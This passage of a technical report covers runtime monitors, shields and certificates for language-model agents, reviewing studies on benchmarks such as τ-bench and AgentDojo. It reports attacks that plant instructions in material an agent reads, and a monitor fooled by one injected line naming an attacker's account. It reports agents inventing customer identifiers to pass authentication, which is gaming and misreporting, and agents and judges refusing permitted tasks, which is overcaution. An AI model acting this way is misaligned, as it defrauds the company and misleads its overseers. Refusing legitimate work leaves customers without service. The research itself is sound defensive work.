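At each step the employees set ok, and then the agent reads it and chooses to wait, promise or pay. Suppose the agent makes a promise while ok is false, which breaks neither rule. On the next step ok is still false, so the monitor blocks the payment. If ok is still false on the step after that, paying breaks the first rule, while waiting breaks the second, as does halting the agent.

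The elimination procedure from reactive synthesis finds the last moment when intervention helps. Here the agent makes one promise at a time, and the procedure removes every state from which the employees can force the agent to break a rule. The table shows which actions keep the agent within the remaining states, with and without a lock that keeps an approval valid until the payment.

| Situation | Safe actions without the lock | Safe actions with the lock |
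|---|---|---|
| No open promise, ok false | wait | wait |
| No open promise, ok true | wait, pay | wait, pay, promise |
| Promise due within two steps, ok true | pay | wait, pay |
| Promise due within two steps, ok false | none | none |
| Promise due now, ok true | pay | pay |
| Promise due now, ok false | none | none |

The agent should never promise anything unless the lock is in place, in which case a promise is safe exactly while the approval is valid. A monitor for the two rules alone would allow the premature promise, because an approval might still arrive in time. ContrAgent would allow it too, since it rejects only calls that make a violation permanent. In an example this small, the company could add the missing rule, G(promise → ok), by hand.

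A *shield* is a program that uses such a calculation to correct a system's actions. Roderick Bloem, Bettina Könighofer and others introduced shield synthesis in 2015. Their shield reads a system's inputs and outputs and changes an output when necessary. The system and shield together must satisfy the safety requirement whatever the system does, and the shield should interfere as little as possible. It is designed to hand control back within a fixed number of steps after an error.

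Mohammed Alshiekh and others applied the idea to reinforcement learning in a 2018 paper. A reinforcement learner improves by trying actions and receiving rewards, so it will try dangerous actions unless something stops it. The shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions at each step or replaces an unsafe choice. One example was a water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry, with a valve that has to stay in position for several steps after each change. Opening the valve when the tank is nearly full does no immediate harm, but the water will reach the top before the valve can be closed again.

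The shield doesn't need a model of the learner, because the calculation allows the learner any action, but it does need a model of the environment. This model may be coarse, but it must include everything the environment might do that affects safety. Planning for the worst case can also leave the learner with few permitted actions. Nils Jansen and others therefore proposed probabilistic shields in 2020, which block an action if its risk of leading to a violation within a limited number of steps is too high compared with that of the safest available action. These shields give the learner more freedom but no longer guarantee safety. In 2023 Steven Carr and others extended shielding to systems that observe only part of their surroundings, where the shield has to account for every state the system might be in.

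All of this applies to a refund agent with three tools and a payment database, but it is much harder to apply to an agent that can browse the web or run arbitrary commands, because nobody has a model of that environment from which to calculate the safe states. Papers on language-model agents often use "shield" for any program that checks the next tool call against the trace. Without a model of what could follow, such a program can't detect a premature promise unless someone has written a rule against it.

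### A simple controller in reserve

A shield has to find a safe replacement for each bad action. An older design, the Simplex architecture, instead switches to a second, much simpler controller. Lui Sha described it in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller runs the system as long as the state stays in a region from which the simple controller could keep the system safe. When the state is about to leave that region, a switch gives control to the simple controller. Engineers have to verify the simple controller, the switch and the boundary of the region, but not the complex controller. Sha's examples include the Boeing 777, whose secondary flight controller used control laws based on the older 747's.

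For the refund agent, the simple controller could be a short program that makes no promises, pays any promised refund whose approval is valid, and passes all other claims to an employee. With the lock in place, it follows both rules as long as it takes over in a state where the table lists a safe action. If it takes over after a premature promise, it may fail just as the agent would.

The refund agent is an easy case because waiting is safe when no promise is open. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its simple controller has to be able to fly it. The design also gives up progress to protect safety. A customer who learns how to trigger the switch can stop automatic refunds, and the company needs a rule for when the agent may take over again.

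### When a verdict can be trusted

A monitor checks a trace, and its verdict applies to the real system only under certain conditions. In 1972 James Anderson set out three such conditions for what he called a reference monitor, a program that controls access to a computer's data. It had to check every access, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to analyse thoroughly. A monitor for an AI agent must meet similar conditions.

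Every relevant action has to pass through the monitor. If the agent can also move money through a command line or a second bank account, a payment tool trace with no violations doesn't rule out a forbidden transfer. The trace also has to include every event that the formula mentions. Kekatos and colleagues tested rules of the form "no risky action without an earlier approval" on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a collection of tests in which attackers plant instructions in the material that an agent reads. The recordings contained no approvals, so the rules flagged every action of a risky type. The recordings also lacked timestamps, so the researchers couldn't evaluate rules with time limits.

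To block an action, a monitor has to check it before it takes effect. A program that reads yesterday's log can help recover money but can't stop a payment. If the agent schedules a transfer for next month, or starts a script that will make one, the monitor has to check the scheduling or the script, because the transfer itself may never pass through the monitor.

The monitor has to use current data. If it takes the value of ok from the agent's own record, it repeats the original agent's mistake. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, which queries the tools' data when the language model proposes a call. In one of the paper's examples, a refund has to go to the original payment method or to a gift card. The trace might not contain the original payment method, so Agent-C compares the proposed account with the order record. As with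 the refund agent's payment tool, the record must not change between the check and the payment.

The agent must not be able to change the monitor, its rules or its records. The monitor should run as a separate program, with passwords that the agent doesn't have. Even then, an attacker may be able to influence the monitor through the data it reads. Kekatos and colleagues wrote a rule that flags a transfer unless the payee has already appeared in a structured field, such as the sender of an earlier transaction. When they added one correctly formatted line naming the attacker's account to the material in the trace, the monitor accepted nearly all the transfers it had previously flagged. They fixed this by trusting a payee only if the name was returned by a lookup that the agent had actually made. An attacker who controls the lookup tool can still get round this fix.

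The monitor itself can also contain errors. Kekatos and colleagues ran their general rules on a second set of recorded attacks with three monitoring programs, one of which has a machine-checked proof of correctness, and all three flagged the same attacks. They did find mistakes in the code that translates tool calls into propositions. It classified a tool as an approval if its name contained certain strings, including "ack" for "acknowledge", so it had counted some tools of the messaging service Slack as approvals.

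## Temporal rules applied to language-model agents

Several research groups have put monitors like these around language-model agents, or run them on records of what agents did. Many of their tests use τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for an online shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow a written company policy while it changes orders or bookings through tools. One rule in the shop's policy requires the agent to identify the customer before doing anything else.

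Researchers often compare newer systems with AgentSpec, which Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun introduced in 2025. Each AgentSpec rule lists an event that triggers it, conditions to check, and a response, such as rejecting a tool call. Some rules can take earlier events into account, but Kamath and colleagues point out that they can't refer to data the tools hold, such as who owns an order.

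### A solver that checks each tool call

Agent-C, which Kamath and colleagues presented in December 2025, checks both the order of the calls and the tools' data. In its rule language, "authenticate before reading an order" has roughly this meaning:

Whenever the agent calls get_order_details for order n, it has already called find_user_id_by_email, and that call found the user who owns order n.

Agent-C applies such rules as follows.

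1. The model generates the name of a tool and then its arguments. If an argument has the wrong type, such as text where the tool needs a number, the software deletes it and the model generates another.
2. When the call is complete, Agent-C looks up any facts the rules need, such as who owns order n.
3. It combines the rules, the events so far and the proposed call into one formula, which leaves the rest of the session open. A solver called Z3 then searches for a way of completing the session that makes the formula true.
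4. If Z3 finds one, the tool runs. Otherwise Agent-C discards the call, and the model generates a new one.
5. If the model uses up its attempts, no tool runs, and Agent-C adds an error message to the conversation.

Suppose the agent's first call is get_order_details. The rule requires an earlier call, so no completion of the session can satisfy the formula. If the agent has instead already looked up the customer, and the order belongs to that customer, Z3 finds a solution and the tool runs.

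The solution Z3 finds may depend on other people's cooperation later in the session. Agent-C would therefore allow the premature promise from the previous section. It also can't make the model carry out a required follow-up. If the model tries to end the session without it, Agent-C records that the session ended in error. Kamath and colleagues' proof of compliance doesn't cover such sessions.

They tested Agent-C on 165 τ-bench tasks and on 34 tasks of their own in which the customer tries to get something the policy forbids. *Conformance* is the share of tasks in which the agent breaks none of the rules. *Utility* is the share of ordinary tasks that it completes without breaking any, and *harm* is the share of hostile tasks in which it breaks the rules and does what the customer wants. With Agent-C, average conformance rose from 77.4 to 100 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7 to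 100 percent for GPT-5. Average utility rose from 71.8 to 75.2 percent and from 66.1 to 70.6 percent. The separate results, in percent without and with Agent-C, were:

| Tasks | Model | Conformance | Utility | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, ordinary (115) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0 → 100 | 76.5 → 80.5 | |
| Shop, ordinary (115) | GPT-5 | 91.9 → 100 | 71.0 → 73.6 | |
| Airline, ordinary (50) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0 → 100 | 42.0 → 43.5 | |
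| Airline, ordinary (50) | GPT-5 | 71.3 → 100 | 38.0 → 42.8 | |
| Shop, hostile (17) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23.5 → 100 | | 29.4 → 0 |
| Shop, hostile (17) | GPT-5 | 70.6 → 100 | | 3.9 → 0 |
| Airline, hostile (17) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1 → 100 | | 11.8 → 0 |
| Airline, hostile (17) | GPT-5 | 78.4 → 100 | | 2.0 → 0 |

The average conformance figures include the hostile tasks. On the ordinary tasks alone, both models already followed the rules about 86 percent of the time. The average utility figures are hard to reconcile with the separate results. Weighting the separate results by the number of ordinary tasks gives an increase from about 66 to 69 percent for Claude and from 61 to 64 percent for GPT-5. These gains are similar to those in the average figures, but the levels are lower.

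Conformance of 100 percent is to be expected if the solver checks the same rules that define conformance, so it is weaker evidence that the agent follows the original policy. For rules that require the customer's consent, Kamath and colleagues added a tool, action_confirmed, which records the consent in the trace. The solver can check that this call came first, but the call shows only that the agent recorded consent, not that the customer gave it. They also assume that no other process changes the tools' data, so an employee who withdraws an approval at the wrong moment could cause the same problem as in the original refund agent.

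The increase in utility is more surprising, since one might expect blocking to reduce the number of completed tasks. The increase was much larger for weaker models. Qwen3-32B, an open model, completed 25.5 percent of the shop tasks within the rules without restrictions, 37.4 percent with AgentSpec and 53.3 percent with Agent-C. With DynaGuard, a language model that judges each call against the policy in English, it completed only 9.6 percent. On the airline tasks, it completed slightly more with AgentSpec than with Agent-C, 38.7 percent compared with 35.8 percent, but AgentSpec let it break a rule in about a fifth of them. Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules for this comparison, and AgentSpec's designers might have written stricter ones.

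Agent-C also worked with rules that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had translated from the English policy. On the shop tasks, Qwen3-8B achieved the same conformance and utility with these rules as with the handwritten ones, although the generated rules tended to contain extra checks. Models often mistranslate requirements, so equal scores on one benchmark are weak evidence that the two sets of rules mean the same thing.

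### Contracts with two verdicts

When an agent makes a bad payment, a company needs to know whether the agent broke its rules or an assumption about its environment failed. ContrAgent, which Xiao and colleagues presented in September 2026, uses contracts to distinguish these cases. For example, a contract may assume that a policy service supplies valid authorization data and guarantee that the agent pays refunds only within the authorized limit.

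Both parts are LTLf formulas built from simple tests, such as whether the agent called a certain tool, whether an amount is at most $42, or how many transfers the agent has made. Each formula corresponds to a finite automaton that reads one agent action at a time. Arithmetic happens outside the automaton, which receives only the true-or-false result of each comparison, so the automaton stays finite even if the amounts have no upper limit.

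ContrAgent then gives two verdicts. The environment verdict shows whether any contract's assumption has failed, and the agent verdict shows whether the agent has broken a guarantee whose assumption still holds. An operator can also see which contract and action were involved.

However, the verdict on a finished session treats a contract as a plain implication, so it has the same loophole as A → S. If the agent pays too much early in a session and the policy service sends invalid data later, the final verdict doesn't count the excessive payment against the agent. ContrAgent would have blocked the payment in live use. A replay computes the verdict after every event, so an auditor should read those verdicts as well as the final one.

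Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement on SOPBench, which gives an agent detailed operating procedures in seven kinds of customer service, from banking to libraries. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 40 tasks for each kind of service. Here "success" means completing a task the procedure permits, and "safety" means refusing one it forbids.

| How the agent gets the procedure | Success | Safety | Added time per task |
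|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 91% | 32% | |
| In its prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| A second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

The prompt worked less well as procedures got longer. With ten or more constraints, the prompted agent completed only 18 percent of the permitted tasks because it refused too often. Switching to a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, reduced safety under the prompt from 94 to 45 percent, while safety with ContrAgent stayed at 98 percent. Success with ContrAgent still fell from 90 to 68 percent, because a monitor doesn't make the underlying model better at the tasks.

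The same contracts did less well on recorded SOPBench runs. They detected 75.1 percent of 5,435 unsafe runs by 23 models, but only 54.7 percent of the 95 unsafe runs by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Xiao and colleagues attribute nearly all the misses to rules their contracts lacked. The 98 percent safety in the live test therefore doesn't mean that the contracts cover 98 percent of what the procedures forbid. ContrAgent grew out of software from Sponsio Labs, where two of the paper's three authors also work.

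### Five general rules on recorded attacks

Both Agent-C and ContrAgent need rules written for a particular set of tools. In a study published in October 2026, Kekatos and colleagues asked how far a few general rules would go. They required an earlier approval for five types of action:

- deleting or cancelling something
- switching off a protection
- paying
- sending data to others
- changing a device or a setting

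Keywords in a tool's name determined its type. The study applied the rules to recorded runs from AgentDojo and from STAC, a collection of 483 attacks in which each step looks harmless until the last one completes the attack. No agent ran during the study, so it measured how often the rules would have raised an alarm, but not how an agent would have reacted to being blocked.

At least one rule flagged the final step of 71.8 percent of the STAC attacks. On AgentDojo, where the agent was GPT-4o, the rules flagged 70.1 percent of the 1,931 successful attacks. In just over half of the successful attacks, the alarm came before the last harmful call. The rules also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3 percent). Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the general rules could help people choose which runs to review, but shouldn't block actions automatically.

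Many of the false alarms come from the lack of approvals in the AgentDojo recordings, which the previous section mentioned. Each rule has the form ¬risky W approved, which is short for

G ¬risky ∨ (¬risky U approved)

If the trace contains no approval, the second half of the formula is false and only G ¬risky remains, so a list of forbidden tools would give the same verdicts. In banking, where paying people is part of the job, the five rules together flagged about four fifths of the harmless runs.

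AgentDojo's runs contain no approvals to record. The user sends only one message, which assigns the task at the start, and never gets a chance to approve a proposed action. τ-bench has longer conversations, and in 52.5 percent of 1,980 recorded runs, the customer gives permission before the agent changes anything. The rules could be usefully applied there, but τ-bench contains no labelled attacks on which to measure detection.

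Suppose a rule lets an agent export data only if the owner consented within the last 24 hours. A monitor needs timestamps to check this rule, because without them it can't distinguish consent given 12 hours ago from consent given 48 hours ago. Kekatos and colleagues showed that the monitor MonPoly accepts the first case and rejects the second, but they wrote the timed logs themselves, so their test doesn't show how common such violations are.

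History becomes useful when the trace contains the right data. In two of the AgentDojo banking runs, the agent reads its inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In one of them it pays a supplier whose account appears in the past transactions. In the other, the account number appears only in an email that an attacker wrote. The three calls are the same, so a rule about types of action can't separate the runs. The known-payee rule from the previous section can:

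∀p G(transfer(p) → p appeared earlier as a sender or recipient)

Replacing the general payment rule with this one reduced false alarms from 44.0 to 24.0 percent of harmless banking runs, but it also reduced detection from 79.2 to 70.0 percent of successful attacks. The attacks that the general rule caught and the new rule missed all pay an account the trace already lists. There were only 25 harmless runs, so false alarms fell from 11 to 6. In a larger sample of 700 harmless banking runs by all the recorded models, the new rule removed 75 false alarms. It can't add any, because it never flags a payment that the general rule would allow.

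Even with the better rule, most alarms would be false if attacks were rare. If one run in a hundred were a successful attack, only about 3 percent of alarms would be correct, compared with 2 percent under the general payment rule. Untrusted text in the trace can also cause a monitor to give wrong results, as the previous section showed.

ContrAgent used a similar idea on AgentDojo and had far fewer false alarms. It blocks actions whose target came from a tool's output and isn't legitimate for the task. In recorded runs of 22 models, this would have reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 18.0 to 5.3 percent, with false alarms at 0.8 percent. However, Xiao and colleagues took the list of legitimate targets partly from the benchmark's reference solutions. A company doesn't have a reference solution for each new request, so the known-payee result is probably closer to what it could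 expect. A second version of ContrAgent reduced successful attacks to 1.7 percent, but its rules came from the same attacks it was tested on.

The two studies also used R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records labelled safe or unsafe by its creators. The five general rules flagged 23.6 percent of the unsafe records and 16.3 percent of the safe ones. ContrAgent found 87.0 percent of the unsafe records, and 97.0 percent of the records it flagged were unsafe. The difference shows how much a monitor's score depends on whether the person writing the rules knew what to look for. ContrAgent's contracts came from R-Judge's own list of risks, whereas the general rules covered only types of action. Many of the unsafe records contain bad advice or leaked private information instead of a forbidden call.

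### Agents that get stuck after a refusal

Blocking bad tool calls may leave a company with an agent that does nothing useful. Sah, Sah and colleagues tested this in *The Verifier Tax* (March 2026), using τ-bench and two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. They compared an agent that calls tools directly with two versions that plan, propose a call, and have a verifier check it. In both versions, the same language model does the planning, proposing and verifying. In one of them, the verifier's prompt includes the company's policy.

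If the verifier rejects a call, the model receives its criticism and tries again, up to three times per turn. The study covered 2,970 runs. A script labelled a run unsafe if the agent

- changed something before identifying the customer,
- made an irreversible change without explicit confirmation, or
- invented data such as a customer's identifier.

The verifier intercepted up to 94 percent of non-compliant actions, according to the paper's abstract, though the introduction gives that figure as a share of runs. Yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks safely. After an intervention, GPT-OSS-20B completed at most 21 percent of its tasks, and almost none of the shop tasks. Many apparent successes were unsafe, mainly because the model had made up a customer identifier to get past authentication. Checking also made the models process 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text.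 Sah and colleagues call these drawbacks the verifier tax.

### Why the τ-bench results differ

Agent-C improved utility on the same benchmark. The two experiments differ in almost every other respect:

| | Agent-C | The Verifier Tax |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Qwen3 (8, 14 and 32 billion parameters), Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 | GPT-OSS-20B, GLM-4-9B |
| Simulated customer | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen2.5-7B |
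| What checks a call | A solver with formal rules and access to the tools' data | The agent's own model with a different prompt |
| When attempts run out | No call runs | The last rejected call runs |

Model size can't explain much of the gap. Qwen3-8B is slightly smaller than GLM-4-9B, yet with Agent-C it completed 42.1 percent of the shop tasks and 39.3 percent of the airline tasks within the rules, compared with 11.3 and 12.0 percent without Agent-C. Models of similar size can differ in how well they use tools, and a weak simulated customer may give the agent wrong or incomplete information. Sah and colleagues also limited conversations to 15 turns for one model and 30 for the other.

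Another possible explanation is that Agent-C has the model generate a new call, while other systems refuse the call and explain why. But the verifier in the other study also gave the model further attempts. Kamath and colleagues compared two ways of regenerating calls with Qwen3-8B. Going back to an earlier point in the output gave a utility of 42.1 percent on the shop tasks, and asking for a complete new answer gave 36.5 percent. On the airline tasks the difference was under three points. They had to use the second method for Claude and GPT-5 because the first needs word probabilities, which those models' providers don't share. ContrAgent refuses calls with a short message, and its agent still completed 90 percent of the permitted SOPBench tasks.

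The quality of the checker seems more important. On SOPBench, replacing a language-model judge with compiled contracts raised the same agent's success from 24 to 90 percent, while safety stayed at 98 percent. The judge had kept safety high partly by refusing allowed calls. DynaGuard's results in the Agent-C study follow the same pattern. A model that can't reliably follow a policy is also unlikely to judge its own compliance well, and in the Verifier Tax experiment one small model was both agent and judge.

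Sah and colleagues let the last proposal through so that the conversation could continue, and counted any resulting violation as unsafe. An interception rate of 94 percent therefore doesn't mean that 94 percent of the bad actions were prevented. A payment tool that refused a request three times and accepted it the fourth time wouldn't enforce its rule. Dantas and colleagues attribute the low rate of safe completion to agents finding other unsafe routes, but some of it may come from letting the last proposal through.

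Finally, the studies count violations differently. Both require a successful task to be free of violations, but under Agent-C's rule for reading orders, an agent that tries an invented email address finds no user and can try again, while the other study treats invented data as a violation. Xiao and colleagues used recorded runs from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench with three domains, to show how much a single rule can affect such scores. Claude 3.7 completed 25 to 60 percent of the tasks on all four attempts, but none without breaking a rule at least once. Nearly all the violations involved a ban on writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the share of tasks completed cleanly on all four attempts rose from zero to 59, 26 and 19 percent in the three domains.

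None of this removes the problem that Sah and colleagues describe. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke a rule in 15 of the 50 airline tasks. Agent-C prevented every violation, but the number of tasks the model completed within the rules rose by less than one on average. Most of those 15 tasks therefore seem to have remained failures, although some may also have been failing for other reasons.

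### How much weight the results can bear

Dantas and colleagues searched six databases in May 2026 for research on specifying, checking and enforcing what language-model agents may do, and included 38 studies. One reviewer did the original screening, and three authors later checked it on a repeated search and mostly agreed. The team rated the risk of bias as low for 6 studies, moderate for 14, including The Verifier Tax, and high for 12. The other 6 made no experimental claims to rate.

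They also graded the field's nine main claims with GRADE, a scheme from medicine for rating the certainty of evidence. Seven received the lowest rating, "very low", which means further studies would probably change the figures substantially. Each of the nine rests on only one or two studies in narrow domains. Runtime monitoring was the most mature form of enforcement they found, though its guarantees covered only single steps or short sequences. In one study of household agents, it reduced unsafe actions by 65.37 percent. The finding that blocking leaves few tasks safely completed comes from one study, and they ask for an independent replication.

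ContrAgent and the replay study by Kekatos and colleagues appeared after the survey's search, so these ratings don't cover them. They share some of the same weaknesses. Each system's developers also chose its rules and ran its tests, and most of the live experiments involve customer service. The logical checks are more reliable than the percentages. Three monitoring programs agreed on the STAC attacks, which makes a software error unlikely, but this agreement can't show that 71.8 percent is a good estimate for attacks on a company's own agent.

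The newest agents in these experiments are Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, both from 2025. Models released in 2026 may break fewer rules on ordinary tasks and recover better from refusals, which would reduce both the benefits and the drawbacks of enforcement. But more capable models aren't necessarily safer with hostile customers. On the 17 hostile shop tasks without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules in 23.5 percent and completed the harmful task in 29.4 percent. The much weaker Qwen3-32B followed the rules in 70.6 percent and completed the harmful task in 13.7 percent, perhaps partly because it was less able to do so.

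## What can be certified about a deployed agent

The phrase "formally verified" is of little use to an insurer or a regulator because it doesn't specify what was proved or about which system. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, which sets out the plans of a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), describes two difficulties with relying on other people's proofs. First, as software takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so people have to audit these with particular care. Second, anyone who didn't produce a proof needs a good reason to believe that it applies to the system in front of them.

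A certificate can deal with both difficulties if it names the property, the model, the version of the software, the assumptions, the tool that checked the proof, and what happens when an assumption fails. For the repaired refund agent, whose payment tool reads the approval and pays in one transaction, it could look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Property | G(refund → ok). Here refund means that the payment tool commits a payment order, and ok means that the approval record is valid at that moment. |
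| Model | The same six states, but the language model may choose any phase next. If it chooses refund while ok is false, the tool doesn't pay and the agent goes to check. |
| Software | Payment tool 2.1, with a cryptographic fingerprint of its code, and the version and settings of the database. Any language model and any prompt. |
| Assumptions | (1) Nothing can change the approval between the moment the tool reads it and the moment it commits the payment. (2) Only this tool can order payments from the company's account. (3) The tool's code behaves as the model describes. |
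| Check | A model checker reached five of the six states, and never (refund, ok false). A separate program confirmed that refund → ok is an inductive invariant. |
| If an assumption fails | The company withdraws the tool's bank credentials, employees pay refunds by hand, and auditors compare every payment since the last successful check with the approval records. |

The last row helps only if somebody notices the failure. For assumption 2, the company can compare the bank's statement with the tool's log every night, since any payment missing from the log must have been made by another route. The assumption could then be false for up to a day before anyone finds out. For assumption 1, testers can try to withdraw approvals while payments are in progress. For assumption 3, they can use trace validation to compare the tool's records with the model. These last two methods check only a sample of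 cases.

The certificate covers one tool, but not everything the agent does with it. Dantas and colleagues found no system that gives a formally grounded safety guarantee for a language-model agent's whole plan. The certificate also doesn't cover GF refund, the property that refunds keep being paid, because that depends on employees approving claims and not withdrawing the approvals.

### What the certificate leaves out

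Every one of these events is compatible with the certificate:

- An employee approves a refund that the customer doesn't deserve.
- An employee approves £50 for Alice, and the tool pays £500 to Bob.
- The tool pays twice on the same approval.
- The agent tells a customer that she has no right to a refund, when she does.
- The agent includes one customer's bank details in a message to another.
- The agent writes a misleading summary of a claim, and an employee approves the claim on the strength of it.

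The company could rule out the second and third events by adding customers, amounts and used approvals to the model and proving a stronger property. The last three are harder to rule out because they involve only calls that the agent is allowed to make, and each call may look normal in the log. In the last case, the agent has in effect obtained its own approval, but the payment still satisfies G(refund → ok). Proving that this never happens would require a formal definition of a misleading summary.

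### What a proof earns in aviation

Aviation regulators have long had to decide how far a proof may replace tests. They approve software only as part of an aircraft, an engine or a piece of equipment. Developers usually follow DO-178C, a standard from 2011 that the American and European regulators both accept. It has five levels based on the worst effect a failure could have, from level A, where a failure could cause the loss of the aircraft, to level E, where it has no effect on safety. Developers have to meet 71 objectives for level A software, covering the requirements, design, code and tests, and 26 for level D.

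Level A tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a program pays when the approval is valid and the amount is within a limit, three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false.

A supplement called DO-333 lets developers meet some of the objectives with formal methods. These include deductive proof, model checking and abstract interpretation, which computes a set that includes every value a program's variables can take. The notation must have a precise mathematical meaning, the developer must justify every assumption, and the method must never report a property as true when it might be false. A developer therefore gets no credit for checking an invariant with a bounded search unless the bound covers every reachable state.

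A proof that code meets its detailed requirements can replace tests of individual routines. Airbus had already replaced such tests with proofs for some of the A380's software under the previous version of the standard. The developer must then check by other means for problems those tests would have helped to reveal, such as missing requirements and code that can never run. If the proof is about the source code, the developer must also show that the compiler preserves the proved property in the executable program. Tests on the real hardware are still necessary because the proof only assumes how the processor and sensors behave. If nobody checks a verification tool's output, the developer normally has to show that the tool is reliable enough for the purpose.

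If similar rules applied to the refund agent, the proof could replace many tests of the payment condition. The company would still have to test the tool with the real database and the real bank connection. Fonseca and colleagues found most of the bugs in verified systems at boundaries like these.

Components that learn from data don't fit DO-178C well. The standard requires developers to trace code back to requirements, but no individual weight in a neural network corresponds to a requirement. Code coverage is also much less informative for these components. A network's code consists mostly of multiplications and additions with very few decisions, so a few inputs can exercise all of the code and reveal almost nothing about how the network behaves on other inputs.

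In 2024 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap that separates "learned" systems, whose training ends before they enter service, from "learning" systems, which continue to change in use. The FAA favours introducing AI gradually and gaining experience with low-risk uses first. In guidance from the same year, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks for evidence about the training data, the training process and the model's performance on new data. The guidance doesn't cover systems that learn in operation. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI. If a provider can replace the language model behind a company's agent without notice, the company would have trouble meeting even the requirements for learned systems, because its evidence might concern a model no longer in use.

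### From a proof to a safety case

A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that high confidence in an AI system requires a safety case with quantitative guarantees, because testers can miss serious failures. It compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the rate fell below 0.4 percent per decade after engineers developed a deeper theory.

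Suppose the company claims that wrong payments will cost it less than 0.5 percent of the money it refunds in a year. The proof supports only one part of the argument:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The tool pays only with a valid approval. | The proof in the certificate |
| The certificate's assumptions hold. | Database tests, a list of everyone with bank credentials, nightly comparison with the bank's statement |
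| Employees rarely approve undeserved refunds. | A second employee re-examines a random sample |
| Payments go to the approved customer in the approved amount. | Tests, or a further proof |
| The company stops payments within a day of a failure. | Drills |

If the second employee finds that one percent of the money goes to undeserved claims, the overall claim is false, however good the proof is. The company can also use the table to decide what to work on next. More work on the payment tool would achieve very little until fewer undeserved claims get through.

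A second safeguard can strengthen a weak part of the argument, but only if it fails at different times from the first. Dalrymple and colleagues state that if two redundant components each fail at most once in n uses, and their failures are independent, both fail together at most once in n² uses. With n = 1,000, that is once in a million uses. But if the payment tool and a separate monitor both read the same approval database, a single false entry makes both fail, and the combined rate may be close to once in 1,000 uses.

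### Ten thousand sessions a day

A small chance of failure per session becomes a large one over many sessions. Suppose one of the certificate's assumptions fails with probability 1 in 10,000 per session, independently of other sessions. The probability that it holds throughout n sessions is (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ. For 10,000 sessions this is about 37 percent, so the chance of at least one failure is about 63 percent. If a company runs 10,000 sessions a day, the chance of at least one failure is about 63 percent after one day and more than 99.99 percent after ten.

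Dalrymple and colleagues use the same formula in a footnote. They write that if the model of the world is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a property proved for n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is a lower bound because a failed assumption doesn't always lead to a violation. For example, the database might let an approval change in the middle of a payment, but the agent pays without approval only if someone withdraws it at that moment.

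Tests can't easily rule out failures this rare. If the assumption held in 3,000 independent test sessions, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate, p, is given by (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p is about 1 in 1,000. For n sessions without a failure, the bound is approximately 3/n. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the company has a 74 percent chance of seeing no failure in the test and a 63 percent chance of at least one on the first day of use.

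If an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles without a test driver intervening, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about three failures per million miles. Dalrymple and colleagues slightly overstate what such a test shows when they suggest that the rate is probably less than one per million miles. A vehicle that fails once per million miles on average has a 37 percent chance of completing the test without a failure.

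To keep the chance of any failure in a year below one percent, the company would need a failure rate below about 1 in 360 million sessions. Demonstrating this with tests alone would take about 1.1 billion sessions without a failure, or almost 300 years at 10,000 a day. Aviation has the same difficulty. A failure that could destroy an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate would take about three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years of flying for a single aircraft. This is one reason DO-178C calls for evidence about how developers built and checked the software rather than a measured failure rate.

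All of this requires failures in different sessions to be independent. Without independence, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 per session allows the chance of at least one failure over 10,000 sessions to be anywhere from 0.01 to 100 percent. If the only danger is a wrong database setting, present in every session or in none, the chance is 0.01 percent, but a failure would affect all 10,000 sessions. If the database instead restarts once in every 10,000 sessions, at an unpredictable moment, and the assumption fails at each restart, at least one failure is certain.

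Dependence between sessions also makes a test less informative than it looks. If 30 testers each run 100 very similar sessions, the 3,000 sessions may be closer to 30 independent observations, for which the upper bound is about 10 percent.

Users' behavior also changes. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous vehicles as they get used to them, and the million safe miles would then no longer be representative of the traffic the vehicle drives in. Customers could similarly learn which stories persuade the refund agent. An attacker can also repeat one effective message in every session, so those sessions aren't independent. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day.

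The proof of G(refund → ok) holds whatever customers write, but its assumptions might not, since an attacker may look for circumstances in which one of them fails.

### After a change

Companies change their agents often, and repeating every check each time would be slow. If the certificate lists what the proof depends on, they can work out which parts to repeat:

| Change | What to do again |
|---|---|
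| New language model or prompt | Nothing in the proof, which allows any request. Repeat the measurements of service quality and the attempts to get round the payment tool. |
| New tool for the agent | Show that it can't order payments or alter approval records. |
| New permission for an existing tool | Show that it stays within the limits the company has set. |
| New version of the payment tool | Check that each changed step preserves refund → ok, and that the code still matches the model. |
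| New database version or settings | Repeat the tests of assumption 1. |
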